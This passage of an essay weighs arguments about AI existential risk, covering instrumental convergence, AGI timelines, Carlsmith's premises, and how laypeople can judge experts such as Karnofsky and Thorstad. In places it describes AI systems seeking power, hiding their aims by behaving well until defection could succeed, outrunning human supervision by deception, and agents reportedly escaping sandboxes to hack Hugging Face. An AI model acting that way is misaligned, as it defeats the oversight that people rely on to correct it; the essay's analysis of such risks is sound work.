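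The usual reply to LeCun and Zador's evolutionary point is instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system may seek power because power is useful for its other goals, even if it has no drive to dominate. Carlsmith adds that the system needn't hate humans either, because people might be in its way. The evolutionary point is therefore a good answer to people who imagine AI as a jealous rival, but it doesn't settle whether instrumental convergence is true.

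Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence don't establish the version that the risk argument needs. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that Thorstad, in his earlier work, and another critic, J. Dmitri Gallow, argue mainly that the case for power-seeking lacks support, and that neither claims to give a full case that AI systems won't seek power. A reader who finds such criticism convincing should give the premise a lower probability, but would need a further argument to put it near zero.

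The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raised a different objection in a *New York Times* article of October 2019. She questioned whether a machine could be clever enough to outwit humanity and still lack the common sense to understand what people wanted from it. This is a strong objection to stories in which a superintelligent AI wrecks the world by following an instruction too literally. It has less force if the system understands what people want but pursues a different goal. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI whose goal is to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent will make it better at losing, but won't lead it to try to win.

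#### Doubt about the priority

People can also accept that the risk exists but think it deserves little attention. A June 2023 *Nature* editorial was headlined *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. This is a claim about how to divide attention, not about the size of the risk.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out one argument of this kind in formal steps. The first premise is that AI can pose an existential risk only because of human frailty, so reducing the relevant frailties would reduce the risk. The second is that there are good reasons to reduce them anyway. The conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on scenarios involving superintelligence or an AI takeover. The paper calls this last step open to debate, and it is the weakest one, because reducing human frailty in general may not be enough to prevent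 a takeover, and specific safeguards may still be needed.

#### How common each doubt is

*Why They Disagree* (2025), by Koçak, Puranam and Truong, gives a rough idea of which doubts come up most. They used several language models to extract the arguments about AI that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast between 2018 and 2026. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. Ten optimistic arguments, each from a different speaker, relied on the claim that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Six relied on the claim that AI lacks dangerous drives because humans design it. The rest varied, so only a minority of the optimistic arguments relied on the date.

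These counts are only suggestive, because a popular podcast's guests are not a random sample of experts and the models had to fill in premises that speakers left unstated. The comparison of LeCun with Yampolskiy is more informative. Koçak and colleagues found that both men treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. Most of their dispute is about whether capabilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure, and neither question depends on the year AGI arrives.

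Surveys rarely separate doubt about the date from doubt about the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the probability of catastrophe into four components and reports that nobody seems to have asked experts to estimate them. Two researchers might both give extinction a 1% chance, one because they think dangerous AI is very unlikely but would almost certainly be fatal, the other because they expect it soon but think it would be easy to control. The two should react very differently to news that AI is advancing faster than expected.

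### The case that slow progress makes AI safer

The best case that slowness lowers the conditional risk is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that people can control AI and that its effects on society will take decades to unfold. A normal technology can still be important, since they count electricity and the internet as examples.

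Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organisations to use those products. Adoption is slow even if invention is fast, particularly where mistakes can kill. A hospital has to check that a system works on its own patients, train its staff and satisfy regulators. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because their owners had to reorganise buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, however quickly its test scores improve.

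This matters for safety because a company or government will trust AI with something important only after using similar systems for less important work and seeing how they fail. An AI that interpreted its instructions in dangerously literal ways would cause trouble in minor jobs first, and nobody would give it more important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to control AI through monitoring, limited access and automatic shutdowns, much as they control other dangerous machinery, rather than rely on giving it the right goals. They think this kind of control will make up a growing share of human work. They regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

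In Carlsmith's terms, this is an argument against premises 4 and 5. Suppose a reader accepts it and lowers the chance of very harmful power-seeking from 65% to 35%, and the chance that it then grows into permanent human disempowerment from 40% to 20%. The conditional risk falls from 7.9% to 2.1%. With Carlsmith's original timeline, the risk by 2070 is 1.4%, which is lower than the 2.4% for the sceptic who only expected a delay. The argument still applies if APS systems become feasible soon, because it depends on how slowly people hand over power to them.

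Carlsmith accepts much of this. He expects early failures to serve as warnings, and thinks serious ones could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. High-profile nuclear accidents, for instance, helped cause large cuts in nuclear power use in some countries. He gives the first premise about harm a probability of only 65%, partly because he expects people to see such warnings before AI does enormous damage.

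But he also gives reasons why slow adoption might not be enough. Less responsible companies and governments may deploy systems they know are risky, which puts pressure on everyone else to do the same. More worryingly, a system with long-term goals may behave well for years after deployment because seeking power would be too likely to fail. Its good record in minor jobs would then win it a more important one. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as a technical problem that researchers can work on, but their argument depends on people solving it, or at least on other controls holding when the system misbehaves. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that those controls could ever be good enough, because more powerful AI systems need more reliable safeguards.

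Slow adoption also doesn't protect against systems that cause harm before anyone adopts them. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, for example, escaped from sandboxes inside the company. The hack was far from an existential catastrophe, and it gave people a chance to learn from the failure, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But it shows that slow adoption can't be the only safeguard.

The argument is strongest for systems whose faults are visible and whose power comes from people choosing to use them. It is much weaker for a system that hides its aims or can gain power without permission. It supports a claim about how fast AI improves, which is easy to confuse with a claim about when AGI will arrive. If AGI arrived in 2080 but became far more capable within months, people would have very little time to correct mistakes. If it arrived in 2030 and improved slowly, they might have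 decades.

A longer wait could raise the conditional risk. Carlsmith expects future societies to be better at detecting and resisting dangerous AI, but he also expects them to have more automated factories, weapons and power grids, which a hostile system could control more easily than infrastructure that needs human workers. Political conditions will also change, and nobody knows whether the governments and companies of 2060 will be more careful than today's. Delay gives people an opportunity to reduce the danger, but a sceptic who expects delay to bring safety has to explain why people will take that opportunity.

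### Deciding what to do before anyone knows the date

Russell uses an episode from nuclear physics to show how quickly an expert's confident prediction can become outdated. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* the next day, then went for a walk in London and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons to split others.

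The story is a good reply to anyone who thinks AGI must be far away because eminent people say so. Rutherford knew as much about atoms as anyone alive, but his forecast failed because he couldn't know about an idea nobody had had yet. AGI may also depend on missing ideas, and the experts best at listing the obstacles may not be able to say when someone will overcome them.

Its force is limited, though. Russell chose a famous case in which an expert was wrong, and a list of cases in which experts correctly dismissed an invention would be much longer. Szilard's idea also needed a suitable element. Other scientists discovered the fission of uranium only in December 1938, and the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945, almost twelve years after Rutherford's speech. So the episode shows that confident statements about distant dates can fail suddenly, but not that AGI is close. It also has no bearing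 on the conditional risk, because Rutherford's mistake about feasibility didn't affect how destructive a chain reaction would be.

The philosopher Toby Ord has a more general reply that doesn't require any expert to be wrong. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he argues that nobody should be confident that transformative AI will come soon or that it will come late. He means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years from now.

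The range is this wide partly because well-informed people disagree, and anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that most of the others are mistaken. The experts' own forecasts are also wide. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is one of the best-known people who expect AGI soon. For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, his median is 2030 and his most likely year is 2028. But he gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by 2028, and a 10% chance that it will take more than about 25 years. A headline that gave only "2028" would be very misleading about his view.

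*Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reaches a similar conclusion from a wider review. It compares the forecasts of company leaders, AI researchers and three groups of forecasters, and finds serious weaknesses in all of them. It concludes that expert opinion neither establishes that AGI will come soon nor rules it out. If 30% of experts said an aeroplane was going to explode and 70% said it wasn't, passengers wouldn't take the lack of consensus as a reason to board.

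Ord argues that a government minister who hears that AGI might arrive in 5 years or in 50 can't simply pick the date that suits the government. He compares such a minister to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts say it might not. Ord also argues against waiting for the experts to agree, since they probably won't until transformative AI is almost here, and by then few useful measures will remain.

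He therefore recommends that governments and academics do more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, when the world would be least ready. But he also defends slow projects, such as founding a research field or training students. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps roughly 80% of its expected value. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be focusing too much on early arrival. Sceptics and worriers could agree on much of this plan despite their different timelines.

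Planning across many dates only makes sense if the conditional risk is large enough to be worth planning for. Ord's argument is a strong reply to someone who doubts only the timeline, but it gives no reason for concern to someone who thinks that AI systems won't seek power or that people will easily stop them. Ng's comparison with Mars justifies ignoring the problem today only if he can be confident that AGI is far enough away that people can start work on the problem later and still finish in time.

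### Why short timelines don't prove the danger

Evidence that AI is advancing quickly can raise an estimate of the risk, but it doesn't prove that AI will be catastrophic. If a new system convinced a reader that APS systems would certainly be feasible by 2070, the probability of Carlsmith's first premise would rise from 65% to 100%. With his other figures unchanged, the risk by 2070 would rise from 5.1% to 7.9%. Further evidence of progress could raise it above 7.9% only if it also made another premise more likely.

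Someone who expects AGI next year still has to explain why the barriers between AGI and existential catastrophe would fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes several of these barriers. A poorly aligned system may lack the permissions it would need to do great harm, its developers may never deploy a dangerous capability, and people may contain a serious failure. Even a worldwide disaster might leave enough people, knowledge and working institutions for humanity to recover. The paper applies this analysis to sudden or spreading catastrophes, and adds that a gradual and permanent loss of human power might not involve any single disaster.

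Some of the people with the shortest timelines don't expect a catastrophe. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Yet *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that he, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have put the chance of doom at roughly 10–25%. Those estimates are alarming from people building the technology, but they mean that all three think AI will probably not destroy humanity.

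Short timelines can raise the conditional risk through their effect on the other premises, just as long ones can lower it. If AGI arrives in three years, researchers have less time to learn how to control it, governments have less time to pass laws, and companies may skip tests to stay ahead of competitors. Short timelines also reduce the risk in one respect, because AGI that arrives soon will probably resemble today's systems, and what researchers have learned from studying them is more likely to apply. As with delay, anyone who argues from short timelines has to say which premise changes and by how much.

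Coxon's forecast requires dangerous AI to arrive and people to lose control of it within five years. Marcus could be right to reject it because five years is too short, and the conditional risk would be unchanged. Ord worries that many people will confuse the date with the risk in 2027, because so many heard about *AI 2027* as a firm prediction when its authors meant it as an illustration. If that year passes without dramatic events, critics may treat the whole risk argument as discredited. They would have good reason to lower their confidence in very early arrival, but they would have learned much less about whether AGI will be safe when it comes.

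## Are there any experts on this question, and what follows if there are not?

There are experts on many parts of the risk argument, such as what current AI systems can do and how people train them. But nobody has a proven ability to judge the whole question of whether advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Marcus complained that Coxon made some claims outside his own expertise, and the same is true of almost everyone who gives a probability of catastrophe, high or low.

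Part of the difficulty is that "expert" can mean different things. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has far more true beliefs about a subject than most people and can use that knowledge to answer new questions correctly. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert only has to know the existing evidence and what the leading researchers think of it. Two people who know the AI risk literature thoroughly can both be experts in this weaker sense and still reach opposite conclusions. At most one of them is right about the risk, and an outsider can't tell which by comparing how much they have read.

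### Choosing between experts without being one

Goldman asks how a layperson who can't assess the technical evidence could still have good reason to trust one expert over another. He suggests looking at the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Three groups have a plausible claim to expertise on AI risk. Machine-learning researchers build AI systems, risk researchers study how those systems could cause a catastrophe, and forecasters specialise in giving accurate probabilities.

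| Test | Machine-learning researchers | Risk researchers | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Mixed: a few have answered the risk argument in detail, but most have not studied it | Good: they have set out the argument and replied to objections | Mixed: they mostly weigh other people's arguments |
| Agreement of others | Poor: they disagree widely | Weak: many agree, but they share sources and colleagues | Weak: different groups of forecasters disagree |
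| Credentials | Excellent for building AI, but not for predicting its effects | Few that outsiders recognise | A scored record takes the place of a degree |
| Interests | Many have money or careers in AI | Many have careers and funding that depend on the danger | Usually less at stake |
| Track record | Little that bears directly on catastrophe | Little that bears directly on catastrophe | Good for the best of them, on questions that resolve within a few years |

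A layperson may be unable to check the premises of a technical argument but can notice when one side keeps answering the other's points and gets no answer in return. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the side giving answers has more expertise. Risk researchers do fairly well by this test, since Carlsmith discusses many objections to his own premises, while some famous dismissals of the risk don't mention the argument at all. But Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may only show practice at debating. People who have defended the same conclusion for twenty years will have a reply to most objections, even if the conclusion is false.

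The number of people who hold a view is weaker evidence than it seems, because agreement adds little when people get their opinions from each other. Goldman says that if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a layperson who knew how each group forms its beliefs still shouldn't side with the creationists. Many risk researchers know each other and read the same websites, which weakens the evidence from their agreement, but machine-learning researchers also share teachers and textbooks.

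A credential shows that specialists think someone has mastered their methods, so it can't be more reliable than their knowledge. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the real expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt despite their many qualifications. LeCun's prize was for machine learning, and no established body awards anything comparable for predicting how AI will affect humanity.

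An expert's interests are often easier for outsiders to check. Goldman describes a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Researchers at AI companies have a similar reason to play down the danger of AI, and risk researchers have a reason to play it up. Goldman considers a bias shared by a whole field more serious than one person's financial interest, because an outsider can't detect it by asking another member of the field. AI risk research may have such a bias if it mainly attracts people who were already worried.

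Someone who speaks against their own interests deserves extra credit on this test. Thorstad criticises AI risk arguments, but he told Jacob Haimes, who hosts an AI safety podcast, that most of the funding for his postdoctoral job came from effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its donors have paid for much of the research on AI risk. Thorstad also had a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder in the same circles. Company scientists who call their own products dangerous may deserve similar credit, though they can also advertise how powerful a product is by warning about it.

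Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right earns the trust of people who know no astronomy.

There will be no day when predictions about existential catastrophe can be checked and compared. If it happens, there may be nobody left to compare them, and if it hasn't happened by 2050, the people who predicted it can say that it is still to come. Outsiders therefore have to judge people who make these predictions by their records on other questions, and forecasters have the best-documented records. But skill at predicting next year's elections may not carry over to an event that has never happened.

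### Karnofsky's case for acting without a field

None of the three groups passes every test, so a sceptic may prefer to wait for better experts. Karnofsky gives the best-known reply in *AI Timelines*, which he published in September 2021, when he was co-head of Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder.

He wrote mainly about when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He put the probability at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100, and concluded that this could be the most important century in history. The claim that AI will cause a catastrophe is a separate one, but people object to both on the grounds that no consensus of experts supports them.

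Karnofsky thinks there is no consensus because the question has no field of its own. To forecast transformative AI, someone has to:

- compare AI systems with brains, which takes neuroscience, and with the abilities of animals, which takes ethology
- estimate what it will cost to train much larger systems by extending past trends
- decide what to expect from nothing more than how long people have been trying and how much they have spent, which is a problem in probability and philosophy
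- judge whether the economy could start growing by more than 30% a year, which takes growth economics and economic history
- find out how accurate earlier predictions about AI were, which is a job for historians

No job or degree covers all of these. Karnofsky particularly objects to relying only on AI researchers. He compares it to asking solar panel or oil companies to forecast climate change. They know part of the answer, but building a technology and forecasting its effects are different skills.

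The comparison works well for dates but less well for the rest of the risk argument. Whether developers can give an AI system the goals they intend is largely a question about machine learning, so the people who train these systems should know more about it than anyone else. They have no such advantage in judging how governments would respond to an AI system that misbehaved.

Karnofsky also doubts that universities are the natural place for this work. Political scientists, for example, mostly explain how governments and voters interact rather than predict who will win an election. He concedes that no consensus supports his forecasts, but adds that none contradicts them either.

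To compensate, Open Philanthropy commissioned outside reviews of several of the reports behind Karnofsky's forecasts. In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines*, Simon and Vasco looked up the reviewers and judged them credible, but did not analyse the reviews. They list seven reviewers for the report that estimates training costs by comparison with the human brain. At least three already worked on AI safety or at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded. Such reviews can catch mistakes, but they are weak evidence that people outside the community would agree.

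Karnofsky imagines a sceptic who finds the idea too wild and suspects that people who think they live in the most important century are deluding themselves. The sceptic has no way to assess the claims, and worries that the few people discussing them are too alike and too cut off from others. Karnofsky has felt all of this himself. He disagrees only with the sceptic's conclusion that we should ignore the matter until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised each other's work and reached the kind of consensus that exists on climate change. He gives three replies.

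#### There may not be time to wait

A field can take decades to mature, and transformative AI might arrive first. Karnofsky himself forecasts a more than 10% chance that it arrives within 15 years. He fears a slower version of the COVID-19 pandemic, in which the best available analysis pointed to something big but institutions weren't used to dealing with anything like it. He also argues that if greenhouse gas emissions had only just started to rise and climate science didn't exist, it would be a very bad idea to wait decades for climatologists before cutting emissions.

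Both comparisons make waiting look worse than it is. Epidemiology was a mature field long before 2020, so the pandemic is an example of people ignoring experts rather than lacking them. It seems obvious to us that the imaginary world should cut its emissions, but that is because climate science has taught us that emissions are dangerous, which people in that world would not know.

The remaining argument is still a good reason to take precautions, much like Ord's argument about the volcano. Which precautions it justifies depends on how much we would have to give up. A modest chance of disaster is enough to justify more research or better safety tests, but a worldwide ban on advanced AI would need much more evidence. The reply is also only a reason not to wait for certainty, and gives no reason to think the risk argument is sound.

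#### Publicity may attract a rebuttal

Karnofsky seriously applies Cunningham's Law, the joke that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. He and his colleagues began by discussing their hypothesis with AI researchers and economists, but couldn't state it precisely enough for anyone to refute, so they wrote technical reports, published them and commissioned reviews. He thinks the hypothesis survived all this. If the people who could refute it find it too silly to bother with, making it better known and more influential may be the only way to get their attention.

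Later events partly support him. Thorstad has written several papers against the main arguments, and Narayanan and Kapoor have set out a detailed alternative view of AI. Their criticism would probably have been less thorough if AI risk had remained obscure.

But publicity also attracts believers and money, and can do so faster than it attracts good criticism. Thorstad told Haimes that it is easy to persuade people on the internet of almost anything, including that vaccines cause autism. Anyone who spreads an idea widely before others have checked it should be sure it is right. This is a reason to show the argument to critics first, as Karnofsky did with his reports. It also counts against his further wish to make the hypothesis more widely accepted so that people will examine it.

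Simon and Vasco raise a different danger, that companies or governments may race to build human-level AI first and spend less on safety if forecasts convince them it is close. They thought Karnofsky's forecast was more likely to have the opposite effect, because his median date of 2060 was later than the median on the forecasting website Metaculus, which was 2055 when he published his essay and 2040 by the end of May 2022.

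#### The demand would block every new idea

Karnofsky's broadest reply is that if everyone ignored ideas that lacked a consensus, no new idea could gain one, however true it was. He thinks people should ask when their standards of evidence would fail, and whether they could live with that failure. He considers some risk of self-delusion worth taking "in exchange for doing the right thing when it counts most."

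This objection to the rule is right, but it isn't evidence for the hypothesis. Supporters of any false idea on the fringe of science could make the same objection, because their idea also lacks a consensus. Karnofsky partly answers this by asking people to look hard for flaws in an idea before accepting it. He objects only if they find none and still dismiss the idea for lack of consensus.

Checking startling ideas for flaws protects people from false ones only as well as they can find the flaws. Suppose that five of 100 startling ideas are true. If careful investigators find the flaws in 80 of the 95 false ideas and never reject a true one, 20 ideas survive, and a quarter of those are true. If they find the flaws in only 45, then 55 survive, and one in eleven is true. A person who waits for consensus avoids all the false ideas but misses the five true ones. Acting on the survivors could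 still be the better policy if the true ideas are important enough and acting on the false ones does little harm.

From 1923 to 1993, Goldman notes, American courts admitted scientific testimony only if the principle behind it had gained general acceptance in its field. The Supreme Court then recommended that judges consider four criteria together, including general acceptance and peer review, neither of which is necessary or sufficient. A reader could treat the argument for AI existential risk in the same way, counting the lack of consensus against it without rejecting it for that reason alone.

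### The demand for proper scholarship

Some critics expect people worried about AI to follow the normal rules of research, even if they don't expect a consensus. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) linked to an interview in which he argued that people who expect AI to destroy humanity need to make a more convincing case. He also thought them too willing to give up freedom and strengthen the state to reduce an uncertain risk. He complained that about 20 years of serious discussion had not produced a single model of how AI would cause a catastrophe. He wanted the worried to publish models whose assumptions others could examine. Instead, he said, they write very long online essays that pile up arguments and make readers more anxious.

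Cowen is right that a model makes it easier to see where people disagree. But his complaint was too strong even in 2023. Open Philanthropy's reports contained detailed models of when transformative AI might arrive, and Carlsmith had already published his six premises with a probability for each. Carlsmith's model is very simple, but its assumptions are explicit and anyone can change them.

A more elaborate model would not necessarily be better evidence. After the interview, one programmer built a small simulation in which AI systems become better aligned at first, then rapidly worse once they are better at deceiving people than people are at supervising them. He says he sent it to Cowen and they agreed that it was interesting but not real evidence. Nobody has observed the events such a simulation describes, so there are no observations of them on which to base its numbers. Some of Cowen's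 critics also point out that people who want to know the chance of a war with China usually consult defence and foreign policy specialists, without insisting on a mathematical model.

Two replies to Cowen's writing on AI address a different point, his claim that nobody can predict where AI will lead. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* accuses him of reasoning that things will be fine because the situation is completely uncertain. That would be a bad inference, but uncertainty is no reason to expect a catastrophe either, so people who are worried about AI still need to make their case.

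*Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* answers that Cowen was also wrong to think that recent AI progress was unpredictable, and that the people who predicted it are the ones now worried. This argument applies Goldman's test of track records. Their record is some evidence that they understand AI, but predicting that a technology will become powerful is different from predicting that people will lose control of it. Many people who correctly foresaw the growth of the internet were wrong about its effects on society.

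A clear advantage of academic journals, which Cowen advises using, is that reviewers can find faults before publication. They might have found the serious faults in the forecasting model behind *AI 2027* before it reached a huge audience. A critic found those faults after the scenario appeared online, and Cowen recommended the critique. Careful criticism is therefore possible without a journal, but publishing online changes when the criticism comes and how many readers see it.

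#### Thorstad's standard

Thorstad is stricter about where the debate should happen. In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, he said that he answers arguments scholars have made in serious papers or books, and refuses to write academic replies to forum posts. He wrote about the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is far beyond ours, because Bostrom and another philosopher, David Chalmers, had defended it in print. He turned to instrumental convergence after Alexander Turner and colleagues published papers on it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

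Thorstad finds that some important claims have almost no literature behind them. Many people who want to put existential risk first need to assume that the risk will soon fall by several orders of magnitude and stay low, since otherwise something else would probably destroy humanity later. A common explanation for this fall is that advanced AI, if it doesn't kill us, will protect us from everything else. The longest written defence of this explanation he could find was a forum comment of one or two paragraphs.

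He also objects to the forecasts themselves. He thinks any forecast combines some sensitivity to the truth with random error and the bias of the forecaster's community. If the question is very hard, the truth contributes so little that the answer is almost entirely noise and bias. He sees signs of this among effective altruists, whose estimates of what will kill us have shifted by orders of magnitude, with everyone shifting together. He declines to give forecasts on the most speculative questions because he expects people to take them more seriously than they deserve.

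This is the best reason to distrust agreement among risk researchers. But opinions can also shift together because everyone has seen the same new evidence, as happened when ChatGPT appeared. And declining to forecast doesn't help a government deciding how much to spend on AI safety, since any budget reflects some view of how likely the danger is.

Pierson questioned the idea that philosophers should leave such arguments alone. If billions of dollars are being spent because of weak arguments, she said, philosophers should be finding the weaknesses. Thorstad agreed that somebody should do it, which is why he writes a blog, but he thinks journals are for a different kind of work.

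Thorstad's own experience makes it harder to hold the lack of journal papers against the risk argument. Two journals rejected his paper criticising instrumental convergence and power-seeking. One editor worried that even a critical paper could make the arguments look legitimate. Thorstad says he often hears this from colleagues, who are grateful to him for debunking what they see as something close to a conspiracy theory but don't think it counts as philosophy. If editors reject criticism of an argument because they consider the argument disreputable, its absence from journals partly reflects its reputation and is weaker evidence about its quality.

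Better scholarship might not end the dispute either. When Thorstad talks to effective altruists, they usually agree within an hour that there isn't much evidence for the disputed claims. He then says the claims are crazy, they say the claims are plausible, and neither side has further reasons to give. Peer reviewers can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but they have no established method for deciding how plausible an unprecedented event is before there is evidence.

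### When silence is evidence

Karnofsky and sceptics of the risk argument both draw conclusions from something that hasn't happened. Karnofsky takes some comfort that nobody has found a fatal flaw in his hypothesis, while the sceptics take comfort that most scholars haven't endorsed the argument.

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg studies this kind of reasoning, including in a 2011 chapter titled *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*. Such reasoning is often sensible. As Goldberg points out in *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, if you haven't heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed, it probably hasn't. But he also describes a friend who refused to believe that extreme poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, because the friend was sure he would have heard about it. Poverty had fallen, but the news had given the decline little attention.

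*How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* sets out Goldberg's five conditions for reasoning from silence. If they hold, silence about a claim can let us know that the claim is false. Here the claim is that the argument for AI existential risk has a fatal flaw.

- **Somebody reports on such things.** Critics of AI risk exist, but few of them work on it full time.
- **They reliably find and publish what there is to find.** This is doubtful if able critics think the subject is beneath them, or if editors reject their papers.
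- **They have had enough time.** Critics have had years to study the older arguments, but much less time for those that depend on the latest AI systems.
- **There has been no report.** Critics have published many objections. What is missing is one that nearly everyone accepts as fatal.
- **You would have come across a report.** Someone who gets all their information about AI from worried people might not hear of a good rebuttal.

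The same paper shows how badly the reasoning can fail when the reporting is unreliable. A white worker in 1980s Detroit hears from a colleague that the police keep stopping Black drivers for no good reason. He doesn't believe it because he thinks the local newspaper would have reported it if it were true. The colleague is right, but racial injustice has kept the story out of the newspaper.

#### How much silence is worth

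We can calculate the effect of silence with the same method as the effect of an expert's dismissal. Suppose again that a reader gives the risk argument a 10% chance of being sound. Suppose also that nobody ever refutes a sound argument, and that critics would have refuted a flawed one by now with a probability of 0.3. A flawed argument then has a 0.7 chance of surviving, and a sound one is certain to survive:

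new estimate = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.1 / 0.73 ≈ 14%

If critics would have refuted a flawed argument with a probability of 0.9, it has only a 0.1 chance of surviving:

new estimate = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.1 / 0.19 ≈ 53%

The same silence barely changes the estimate in one case and raises it more than fivefold in the other, solely because of how hard the reader thinks people have looked for flaws. In 2021, when few scholars outside the community had examined the argument, 0.3 was a more reasonable figure than 0.9.

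Experts sometimes agree on a mistaken rebuttal, so it is generous to assume that nobody would rebut a sound argument. If a sound argument had a 10% chance of being wrongly rejected in this way, the 53% would fall to 50%.

Economists, security specialists and philosophers might have come to accept the risk argument by now if it were sound, but these potential supporters have also been silent. Suppose that a flawed argument never wins general acceptance, and that a sound one would have had a 30% chance of winning it by now. The lack of acceptance then lowers the reader's estimate that the argument is sound from 10% to about 7%. If the chance is 90%, the estimate falls to about 1%.

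Readers have seen neither a general refutation of the argument nor general acceptance of it, and they should take both facts into account. The table shows what follows from them under different assumptions.

| Chance that critics would have refuted a flawed argument by now | Chance that a sound argument would have won acceptance by now | Estimate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 10% |
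| 90% | 30% | 44% |
| 30% | 90% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% |

If the two chances are equal, the stalemate is no evidence, however long it lasts. To learn anything from it, a reader needs a reason to think one outcome should have come sooner than the other.

Critics need to refute only one premise of a six-premise argument, while its supporters must convince people of all six, so refutation should be quicker than acceptance. But several of the premises are about systems that nobody has built, and critics can rarely prove such a premise false. They can show that the evidence for it is weak, as Thorstad tries to do, but that only lowers its probability. These considerations roughly cancel out, so the stalemate should change most readers' views very little.

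### What has grown up since 2021

Karnofsky said there were no large institutions devoted to these questions and hoped that this would change. Much of it has.

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest equivalent to the reports that governments commission on climate change. Bengio chairs the report, which grew out of a summit of governments at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Outsiders can use it to look up what specialists know about AI's capabilities and risks. It records that experts disagree about how likely we are to lose control of AI, so the field has some of the maturity the sceptic asked for but still lacks consensus.

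Governments also have their own specialists. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and in 2025 renamed them the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their staff test advanced AI systems, for example to see whether a system could help someone carry out a cyberattack. These specialists can build the kind of track record Goldman wants. If they say a system can't do something and a user gets it to do so a month later, everyone can see they were wrong.

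Philosophers have begun to argue about the risk where Thorstad wanted them to. He told Pierson and Gibert that some good papers on instrumental convergence had appeared since he wrote about the singularity, which is why he could write a reply, published in 2026. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* and the work of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give critics a precise version of the argument to attack. A layperson can now follow an exchange in which each side answers the other.

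In September 2026 Hinton and Bengio published a joint paper on the pace of AI progress with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. It matters that people who compete to build these systems signed the same document as two of the best-known people warning about them. But co-authors discuss a text until all of them can sign it, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of people reaching the same view separately. Pachocki and Clark also have a large financial interest in AI, as do many of the other people who know the newest systems.

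AI risk is therefore a field in Goldman's weaker sense. Several hundred people now know the evidence and the main positions, and many of them have credentials that an outsider can recognise. But they haven't shown that they can answer the main question correctly.

The new expertise also covers some premises of the risk argument much better than others. Government evaluators and machine-learning researchers can tell us a lot about what AI systems can do and whether they behave as their developers intended. Economists can study how quickly companies adopt AI and how much competition pushes them to take risks. The expertise is weakest on Carlsmith's fifth premise, that harmful power-seeking would grow until nearly all of humanity had permanently lost power. Historians and security specialists know about coups, wars and collapsed states, but none of those involved an opponent more capable than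 every human.

A layperson can therefore defer to specialists on some of the premises, and will get better answers that way than by asking one famous person for an overall probability. But an evaluator's finding that today's systems rarely deceive their users doesn't settle the premise, which is about much more capable systems. Someone has to judge how far the finding applies to those systems and then multiply the probabilities. Karnofsky could find no credential for that job in 2021, and no institution awards one now.

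## Do people believe in the risk because they studied it, or study it because they believe?

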